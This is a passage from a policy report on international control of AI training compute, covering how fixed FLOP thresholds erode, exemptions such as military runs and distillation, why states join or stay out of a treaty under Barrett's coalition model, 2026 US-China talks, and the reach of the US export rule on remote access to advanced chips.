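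A limit of 16 may also be too low to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that the limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Yet Scher and colleagues say the treaty body might have to lower it, for example to eight.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

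Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If the compute that a given result requires falls by a constant factor each year, the time until a result that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 10²⁴ is:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Sources disagree about the size of the yearly factor. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster trend, but gives no figure. The factors of 6 and 60 in the table are assumptions, included to show how much the results depend on the yearly factor. The last column applies the same reasoning to hardware and gives the time until one H100 can do what 16 do now.

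| Yearly factor | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years from 16 H100s to one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Even at the slowest rate, developers could match the results of a 10²⁶ run within about four years while staying under a threshold that now prevents this. The tenfold improvement that the commenter allowed for would take only about two years. A constant rate is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump could make a threshold obsolete with little warning.

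For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods and would allow monitored runs to use only techniques from an approved list. It is doubtful that governments could enforce these restrictions, because algorithms spread easily. But without them, Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they are not sure anyone could monitor those computers.

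The other remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but a lower threshold covers more actors. The roughly 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025 could form about 700 clusters of 29,000, each able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or about 70,000 clusters of 290, each able to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost a developer around a million dollars on rented chips.

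Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors can break the agreement. They do not expect control to weaken inside declared data centres, where inspectors monitor each chip. Finding hidden sites would become unmanageable first. Satellites reliably detect data centres with more than about 10,000 H100 equivalents but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, a site just below that size could pass 10²⁶ FLOP within a year and 10²⁴ within three days. Inspectors would have to find most potential violators of a 10²⁴ threshold by other means, such as sales records and informers.

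Most schemes allow their thresholds to be revised. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would need the governing council's approval to last beyond 30 days. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review thresholds at least once a year and another to revise them as often as every couple of months.

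The direction in which the thresholds should move is less clear. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to change as those models improve. Progress in the leading models therefore strengthens the case for raising the EU threshold, so that it still covers only the leading models. MIRI wants to stay below a level of danger that does not depend on what other developers have achieved, so better algorithms are a reason to lower its threshold. An international body would have to choose between these aims before it could write a rule for updating the thresholds.

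### Activities outside most thresholds

Some training is out of scope however much compute it uses. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act's duties on general-purpose models also begin only when a developer places a model on the EU market, so they would not normally apply to a model that a defence ministry trained for itself. In the four-run example, run A accounted for 5 of the 8 units of covered compute. If it were an exempt military project, the covered share would fall from 80 to 30 per cent, even though the run's site, owner and developer were all in a member state.

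Scher and colleagues keep military data centres in scope, because otherwise neither the US nor China could be sure that the other had stopped. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. The drafters concede that other members may see this as unfair. Any treaty would probably face the same difficulty, since the projects that most worry a rival government are also the ones their owners least want to show.

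Training thresholds also leave out most of the compute that a finished model uses when it runs. This omission has mattered more since the release of OpenAI's o1 and similar systems, which give better answers when they compute for longer, so two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in what they can do. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include this compute. A practical obstacle is that a developer can plan a training run but cannot know in advance how intensively people will use the model.

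The MIRI draft allows existing models to keep running and says that controls on their use would be more invasive than controls on training. It treats their continued use as acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of much research towards superintelligence. This argument weakens as more capable models appear before a treaty takes effect.

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The European Commission does not require developers to count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total, even if the same company owns both. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate outputs from it, and uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a second model on those outputs. The second model's total would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold, though much of its ability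 came from a model far above the threshold. If the Commission learns of such a model, it can still classify it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

The draft and the EU rules both make allowances for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and nobody can recall those copies. The draft therefore permits the use of existing models and caps only further training. The EU gave developers until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, and does not require them to retrain a model where that is impossible.

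Consumer chips are mostly outside the proposals too. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics cards could produce a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a large enough collection of these cards would count towards the 16-chip limit, but cards in separate households would not. Training spread over many small sites could also escape a rule that depends on the size of each site.

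### The case for compute thresholds

Regulators would prefer to measure what a model can do, but they can only test that after training, which MIRI argues may be too late if the model is dangerous. Training compute can be forecast before the run starts, tends to rise with capability, and leaves evidence on chips that inspectors can check. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold keeps most small developers out of scope.

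The alternatives that Scholefield and colleagues review also have weaknesses. A model's design and training algorithm are hard to quantify, and the quality of training data has no standard measure. The number of weights is easy to state, but it correlates with training compute and is harder to monitor. Capabilities are hard to predict, so a threshold based on expected capabilities may be hard to enforce. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal study, calls compute thresholds one of the best options currently available for deciding which models need further scrutiny, provided regulators can update them.

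This defence is strongest when the threshold is only a first filter. In the EU, a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so it can correct errors in either direction. MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP requires setting the threshold correctly in advance. MIRI calls its number a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and pre-treaty algorithms.

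## Which states and companies join, and why others stay out

Membership affects coverage at least as much as the choice of threshold does. There is no record yet of states joining or refusing a body for training compute, so the evidence comes from published designs, government and company statements from 2026, and economic theory about when states keep agreements.

### Proposed memberships

The MIRI draft treaty would begin with the US and China, which would form an Executive Council, appoint the head of the treaty's technical body and fund its regular budget. The council could act only by consensus, and either state could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues would let the council admit other powerful states but prefer to keep it small, because rules are easier to change when few governments have to agree. Every other state could join as an ordinary party, and states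 that refused would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. The US and China host about 82 per cent of AI compute, and Scher and colleagues expect them to bring in nearly all other states through their influence, access to infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency starts from the US and its allies. He thinks the agency would probably not include China, because of general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to US chip export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. The companion Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny chips to uncertified states, needs active participation only from the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the suppliers are. Belfield expects them to cooperate because none would want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut its own safety rules. An excluded state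 could regain access by complying, which he considers less hostile to China than export controls that offer no such option.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023. As Belfield describes it, this body would certify jurisdictions, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor individual companies and data centres. It is modelled on the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. None of these is backed by an agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without approved safeguards. Certifying jurisdictions makes a government answerable for every developer on its territory, so a country could lose its certificate because of one badly supervised company. A careful company in an uncertified state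 could not qualify on its own.

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is less demanding than MIRI's ban. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of the models, their security and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. In 2024, according to Belfield, ten countries and the EU had agreed to form such a network, while China had only committed to founding an institute. If the membership stayed the same, institutes from the US and its partners would decide whether a Chinese training run could continue, which China would be unlikely to accept.

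Some proposals would reserve the largest runs for a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one that sets the limit at 10²³ FLOP and another at 10²⁴. Belfield proposes a similar public-private partnership, in which the US and its allies would train frontier models together and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Companies in these schemes would have to give up their own largest runs.

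A partnership of middle powers would include neither the US nor China. It would cover at most 18 per cent of AI compute, counted by location, and almost no frontier training, counted by the developer's home country. But its members could include the Netherlands and South Korea, which have essential chip suppliers. For the same reason, a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team names the Netherlands and Taiwan as key players in any agreement. The partnership could probably achieve more by bargaining over these supplies, or by building its own model to a common safety standard, than by regulating training runs on its territory.

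Companies can make commitments without waiting for governments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among leading developers, and more international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that month in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei's call, but his support does not by itself commit xAI to the proposal.

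Anthropic and OpenAI had access to about 18 per cent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so evaluators in both companies could observe a good deal of frontier training. But admitting an evaluator does not commit a company to stop a run if the evaluator objects, and either company could end its voluntary commitment. Slowing down also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. Amodei's other two steps address this problem, and neither company can take them alone.

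### Taiwan's treaty position

Because TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, a treaty that did not cover the island could not track new AI chips from the time they are made. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. China would probably refuse to sign a treaty that Taiwan joined as an equal party. If China signed on Taiwan's behalf, inspectors would still need permission from the government in Taipei to enter the factories.

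Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the US. Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for compute. Taiwan would declare that it considers itself bound by the compute agreement and would open its sites to inspection without signing.

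This solution would bind Taiwan to rules on its most important industry without giving it a vote on them. In the MIRI design, the solution would also need China's consent, because the council decides by consensus. Belfield's agreement would avoid that veto if China stayed out. But China could then see the pact as doubly hostile, because it would treat Taiwan as a partner and deny chips to the mainland.

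### What the US and China have agreed

Diplomacy in 2026 produced much less than any of these designs. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. US officials proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese statement was vaguer, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control, according to the defence-policy publication War on the Rocks (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

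Bessent said in November that the two governments had begun this work. He expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the understanding has "nothing to do with competition". The US broadcaster VOA notes that neither government included the agreement in a written statement, so outsiders have only his description of what Xi accepted.

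War on the Rocks, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, classed the September measures as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The September measures include no verification or enforcement and do not restrain development. In the formula for the share covered, s is therefore zero for every training run. The Shenzhen understanding does not change that, because it concerns military operations, not training. Still, if the two governments do compare methods for testing models, they will have some of what a later treaty's auditors need. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

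Trump has rejected slowing down AI development. In September he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said the US must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. In his November speech against "globalist regulation", he opposed anything to "control or stifle" the technology, but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

China's position is less explicit. When reporters asked about the US executives' calls to slow down, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He wanted "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, takes this as a sign that China will keep to its own course. But China's internet regulator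 has also updated its AI safety framework, which warns that the technology may outgrow human control. Guo did not say how China would respond if the US offered to slow down at the same time, and the MIRI design depends on that response.

### Why a state may prefer to stay out

Even governments that agree on the value of restraint may not join an agreement. The economist Scott Barrett explained why in a 1994 paper on environmental treaties. In a simple version of his model, N identical states each choose an amount of effort, q. For AI, effort could mean training that a state forgoes or money it spends on safety. Every state benefits from the total effort, Q, but pays only for its own:

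payoff = Q − q²/2

A state outside the agreement considers only itself. One more unit of effort brings it a benefit of 1 and costs it about q, so it stops at q = 1. The members of an agreement choose the effort that is best for them as a group. If there are k members, one more unit from any of them brings the group a benefit of k, so each continues until q = k. The total is therefore:

Q = k × k + (N − k) × 1 = k² − k + N

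Suppose that one member leaves. It cuts its own effort from k to 1. The remaining k − 1 members each cut theirs from k to k − 1, because the group that benefits is now smaller. Total effort falls by 2(k − 1), and this is what the leaver loses. It saves k²/2 − 1/2 in costs. A member therefore stays only if:

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

Multiplying by two and rearranging gives k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. This is true only for values of k from 1 to 3. N has dropped out, so an agreement can have no more than three members whether the world has ten states or 190. With ten states, the results are:

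| Members | Total effort | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without any agreement, each state gets a payoff of 9.5. A full agreement would give each of them 50, but any one of them could then get 81.5 by leaving. States keep leaving until three members remain, and total effort ends at 16 instead of 100. Each outsider then gets 15.5 and each member 11.5, so every state is better off than without an agreement but would rather leave membership to others. Other assumptions about costs and benefits can support larger agreements, but Barrett found that these tend to occur where full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

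Several of the model's assumptions do not fit frontier AI, including the assumption that states are identical. The US hosts 72 per cent of AI compute, so an agreement with two or three members could cover most of it, which makes the model's limit of three members less discouraging than it looks. But the US, whose membership matters most, also has the largest lead to give up.

The model also has no penalties. If leaving costs a state an additional amount P, it stays as long as:

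P ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

A penalty of 1.5 would be enough to keep a fourth member in. Keeping all ten in would take a penalty of 31.5, nearly two thirds of what each gets from staying. Losing access to chips might well be that serious for a state that imports all of them, but it would matter less to China, which makes some of its own. Members would also have to be willing to impose the penalty, even though they would lose sales and risk retaliation.

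The states in the model also do not pay each other. If a fourth state joined an agreement of three, the existing members would gain 2.5 each, or 7.5 together. The newcomer would lose 1.5 compared with staying outside, so the others could easily compensate it. But each of the original three would then have a reason to leave. The four members would have 56 to share, and each could get 15.5 by leaving, so keeping them all in would take 62. Side payments work only if some members will stay for other reasons, such as domestic law or fear of the technology.

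The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that outsiders keep their effort at 1 whatever the members do. With leakage, outsiders reduce their effort, because members' restraint makes it easier for them to win customers, hire staff and possibly take the lead.

### When one outsider decides the outcome

In Barrett's model, a unit of effort brings the same benefit whichever country makes it. Climate change works roughly this way, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Some harms from AI may be similar, such as a general rise in cyberattacks. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects a single uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter where a developer builds it. If so, restraint by nine states would not protect anyone if a tenth let a developer build one.

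The calculation changes when the benefit depends on the lowest effort instead of the total. Suppose that each of ten states gets 10 times the lowest effort, minus q²/2, where q is its own effort. If all of them choose q = 10, each gets 50. A state that cut its effort to 1 would lower everyone's benefit to 10 and end up with 9.5. Since no state has a reason to leave, an agreement among all ten can last without penalties.

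The obstacle is now a state that doesn't share the concern. Suppose one of the ten states values each unit of the lowest effort at 1 instead of 10. It will choose q = 1, and any effort above that by the others is wasted. Raising its effort to 10 would leave it 40.5 worse off and each of the other nine 40.5 better off. The nine could make up its loss by giving it 4.5 each, but it could demand much more, because they gain nothing unless it raises its effort.

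Scher and colleagues expect states to join once they understand the risk. That is plausible if one outsider can destroy everyone and governments come to believe it, because free-riding then stops being attractive. Governments do not all believe it in December 2026, and the president of the state with the most compute has dismissed the danger. If governments instead believe that AI's harms build up gradually and that the winner of the race will gain a great deal, they have the incentives in Barrett's model, and the prospect of a lead makes staying out more attractive still.

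### What a pause by members buys

If members stop at the current frontier, the nearest non-member eventually reaches it. The time this takes is:

time bought = lag ÷ relative pace

The lag is how many months behind the non-member is at its usual pace. The relative pace is its speed during the pause divided by its usual speed. A non-member six months behind catches up in six months if it keeps its usual pace. If it has relied on copying the leaders and slows to half speed, catching up takes a year. If it recruits the leaders' idle researchers and works one and a half times as fast, catching up takes four months.

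Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think the next actor would take a couple of years to catch up if both countries paused. They cite a 2025 comparison of countries' models by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, so the estimates predate models released in 2026.

A rough estimate from 2026 hardware figures is that about 200,000 H100e could match the extrapolated largest run of mid-2026 in a year. China's 10 per cent of the world's AI compute would be about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of that could complete the run in a year, and one with a fifth could do it in six months. Because the leaders would have stopped, the target would stay fixed while better algorithms made it easier to reach. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same result would need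 only about 67,000 H100e a year later. Lack of chips would therefore not delay a determined Chinese effort much beyond the six months to a year that such a run would take. This estimate does not cover whether the developer's data and methods would be good enough, or whether it could obtain so many chips for one model.

Other 2026 estimates cover parts of the lag. ChinaTalk's November article estimates that remote access makes a difference of about six months in AI lead, so a US pause that left foreign data centres open to Chinese developers would probably gain less time than one that cut off their access. Bessent, defending his government's export controls, said the same month that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. But a country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in models if it can buy, rent or smuggle the chips.

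If the US and China paused together, the rest of the world would still have about 3.6 million H100e by the same calculation. That is many times what the run would need, although the US could try to withhold the chips that its companies own. If those chips stayed available, the estimated "couple of years" must come mainly from a shortage of experienced developers. That period could shrink quickly if researchers moved, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team fears because so few people can advance frontier AI.

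A member that pauses for the whole lag also uses up its lead. If the US stopped for four of the six months and then resumed at its old pace, it would still be about two months ahead. A four-month pause might be enough to repair a security flaw or test one model properly. The research that MIRI has in mind could take decades, so even a two-year pause would be too short. MIRI's plan therefore needs nearly every capable state to join, or some way to hold back those that refuse. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence, so an outsider that caught up might not be dangerous immediately.

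### Harms from non-members, and how MIRI would respond

The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists many ways a state outside the treaty could damage it without building a superintelligence. The table lists the main ones with the team's proposed responses.

| Harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| The outsider trains a prohibited model | Denial of chips, then sanctions, cyber operations, and seizure or disabling of hardware |
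| Members secretly move research there | A ban on funding, teaching or otherwise assisting prohibited research anywhere |
| Researchers emigrate | Discouragement of travel, the risk of arrest, and funded jobs in safer research |
| The outsider's companies undercut those of members | Import bans on its AI services |
| Monitoring the outsider is expensive | Founding members carry most of the early cost |
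| Better algorithms or chips reduce the hardware that a dangerous run needs | Diplomatic pressure, and power to tighten thresholds at once |

Some of these harms make others worse. Monitoring costs are hardest on small countries, which have little intelligence capacity. These countries may stay out to avoid the costs, leaving more states to monitor and fewer to share the expense. Companies that lose business to unregulated competitors may lobby their governments against joining. Companies outside the treaty have an even stronger reason to lobby, since they would keep the profits from a risky model while everyone shared the damage. If one state rushed to build superintelligence, members that doubted they could stop it might leave the treaty and join the race.

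To attract states, the team would offer access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Poorer countries would also receive money from wealthier members and technical help. These offers seem well suited to states with few chips of their own. They would appeal less to a state with a strong AI industry, which would give up the freedom to develop new models in exchange for compute it could have bought anyway.

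The penalties have a similar weakness. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as models for dealing with states that defy such rules. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and if a single superintelligence would be fatal, one such failure is enough. The threat to seize another country's hardware is also credible only against a state that cannot retaliate, which excludes any nuclear power.

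Under the draft, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and it remains liable to sanctions or worse if it then races for superintelligence. These terms would discourage members from leaving, but they would also make a hesitant government think harder about joining, since it could not leave with its AI industry intact.

The team says partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", but also that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk. Both statements can be true if the aim is delay and better odds of detection. A partial pause would not fully protect a government that gave up its lead in the hope of complete protection.

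### Pressure on China, and the objections to excluding it

Since China can do without most of these inducements, some US authors propose pressure. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and concludes that the US must be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a deal that binds both sides. In Barrett's model, the threat raises P, the cost of staying out.

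Events in 2025 and 2026 give some reason to doubt that US threats would bring China into a deal. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after "massive – and effective" Chinese retaliation. Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions* reports that Beijing promised "all necessary measures" when the US proposed penalties on Chinese AI companies for allegedly copying US models. Withholding chips may also be a weaker threat than it was. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. A threat works better when the other side can end it by agreeing, and the US has tightened its chip controls without offering to lift them in return for a deal on the pace of AI development.

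Salib's premise also conflicts with part of Amodei's plan. Amodei wants international cooperation, but he also wants the US to keep its lead and tighten controls on chip exports to China. If Salib is right about what China would refuse, these policies cannot produce a joint slowdown. A Global Times editorial quoted by Mint similarly accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper speaks for a government with an interest in weaker export controls. Still, China would have little reason to obey rules whose stated purpose included keeping it behind.

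Other excluded states have a complaint about fairness. Belfield expects critics of his chip agreement to repeat an old objection to the NPT, that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote in 2024, so they would be among the first to lose supplies. They could comply and obtain a certificate, whereas the NPT gives states no such route to nuclear weapons. But the states that make the chips would still decide whose regulation was good enough. The inequality is more explicit in the MIRI draft, which gives the US and China vetoes that no other party has at the start.

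Many opponents in the US worry instead that an agreement would help China. Trump said in September that people who warn about AI were "playing right into the hands" of those who want to stop it, possibly including China. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the US technological lead and that inspections might reveal sensitive information. Belfield adds that democracies should not accept safeguards that others ignore. Barrett's model omits this worry because each state in it cares only about its own payoff, not its rival's. A government that minds being overtaken may refuse a treaty that would make both countries safer. Better verification would reassure it about cheating, but not about losing its lead.

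## How far members' laws reach abroad

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent. An international body for training compute could therefore not order a non-member to register data centres or admit inspectors. A non-member could choose to accept particular duties in writing without joining, much as Scher and colleagues propose for Taiwan.

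Members can, however, apply their national laws to some people, companies and goods abroad. If every member passed the same law on training runs, it would reach some runs in non-member states. The number would depend on which jurisdictional links the members claimed.

### Grounds for applying a law abroad

A state's claim to regulate is strongest over what happens on its own territory. The state that hosts a data centre can regulate the building, the power supply, the chips and everyone who works there, whatever their nationality.

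A state can also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. International law generally assigns a company to the state where it is registered, so a US cloud provider's subsidiary registered in Malaysia is formally Malaysian. The US can order the parent to keep certain training runs off the subsidiary's chips, but Malaysia can give the subsidiary different orders.

Some states claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. US courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on this ground since the 1940s. It is a weak ground for regulating training abroad, because a model usually has no effect in other countries until someone releases, uses or steals it. Members would have to base their claim on the risk alone, and governments disagree about how large that risk is.

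Control of market access is less contentious. A state can set conditions for selling a product on its territory, including conditions on how a foreign company made it. The company can avoid them only by not selling there.

US export controls rest on the more disputed claim that certain goods made with US technology stay under US law after they leave the country and change hands. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding foreign subsidiaries and licensees of US companies to supply equipment. European governments called the order unlawful, Britain told companies to honour their contracts, and a Dutch court made a US-owned company in the Netherlands deliver goods that the US had prohibited. The US withdrew the order within five months.

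China's foreign ministry calls claims that a country's laws apply abroad "long-arm jurisdiction", and it used the phrase for the newest US chip rule, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But China made a similar claim in October 2025, when it announced that it would require licences for foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It then suspended the plan under a trade truce.

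In the four-run example, which left out where the models were sold and the origin of the chips, run C was beyond the members' reach. If its developer sold the model in a member state that regulated such sales, or if the chips were American and the US were a member, the run would have a jurisdictional link and the share covered would rise from 80 to 95 per cent.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

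A state has much more power to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in 1927, after a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. The court let Turkey try the French officer, who had since landed in Istanbul. But it also held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission.

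US officials cannot enter a Malaysian data centre to check what it is training unless Malaysia lets them. Without that permission, they can still fine a company with assets in the US, arrest a manager who travels there, ban a product from the US market or stop the supply of new chips. These measures put little pressure on an operator that has no US assets or sales, has no managers who travel to the US and needs no new chips.

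Wider legal reach may therefore add little to the effective share, which accounts for non-compliance. If members' laws reached run C but it had only a 20 per cent chance of complying, the share covered would rise by 15 points, but the effective share would rise by only 3, from 60 to 63 per cent.

A foreign government's own training project is the hardest to reach, because the site, chips and developer all belong to the same state. State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from trying another state for acts of government or seizing its property used for public purposes. The exceptions for commercial dealings might expose a state-owned company that rents out chips, but not a defence ministry's laboratory. The ministry also has no product that a foreign regulator could keep off the market. Outsiders usually have leverage only through the origin of the chips, which lets them refuse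 new chips but not recover those already delivered.

### The US rule on rented chips

The most ambitious law of this type is an export rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. US regulations already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The new rule is intended to stop these rentals, mainly through section 744.24 of the BIS regulations.

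Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips under US export control, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US export law often exempts foreign products in which controlled US parts make up only a small share of the value. BIS has removed that exemption here, so a US chip is still subject to the rule when it is built into a foreign server.

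The section applies to data centres anywhere outside the US. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule, by its terms, does not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in a US data centre, because those chips have not been exported. The US could regulate such a rental under other laws, since the data centre is on its own territory.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore covered, even if all its staff work in Singapore.

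Using an intermediary does not avoid this test. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule extends to a non-Chinese customer that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company, or that supplies a Chinese company with models. Separate data centres also count as one if they share work over a network as a single pool.

An exporter counts as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware that one is highly probable, so it cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether any are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by Chinese entities. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

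The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires a licence, as an export would. Whoever has the hardware must obtain the licence, even if they played no part in importing it. Exporters must warn their customers of this when they sell without a licence, according to the National Law Review (2026).

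Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. For chips already in place whose use has not changed, BIS seems to rely mainly on the threat of blocking future deliveries. That threat should work on an operator that plans to expand, but much less well on one that is content with the chips it has.

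BIS will decide on applications case by case. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted to barred users too high in these countries. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese developer.

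BIS will also consider how well each of the five countries enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US officials. It can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and new licensing requirements against states that tolerate evasion. Since the US cannot itself police a data centre in Johor, it is using the supply of chips to get the Malaysian government to do so.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

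The permitted amount is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review also arrives at 758, and calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed the limit. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 758 H100s perform:

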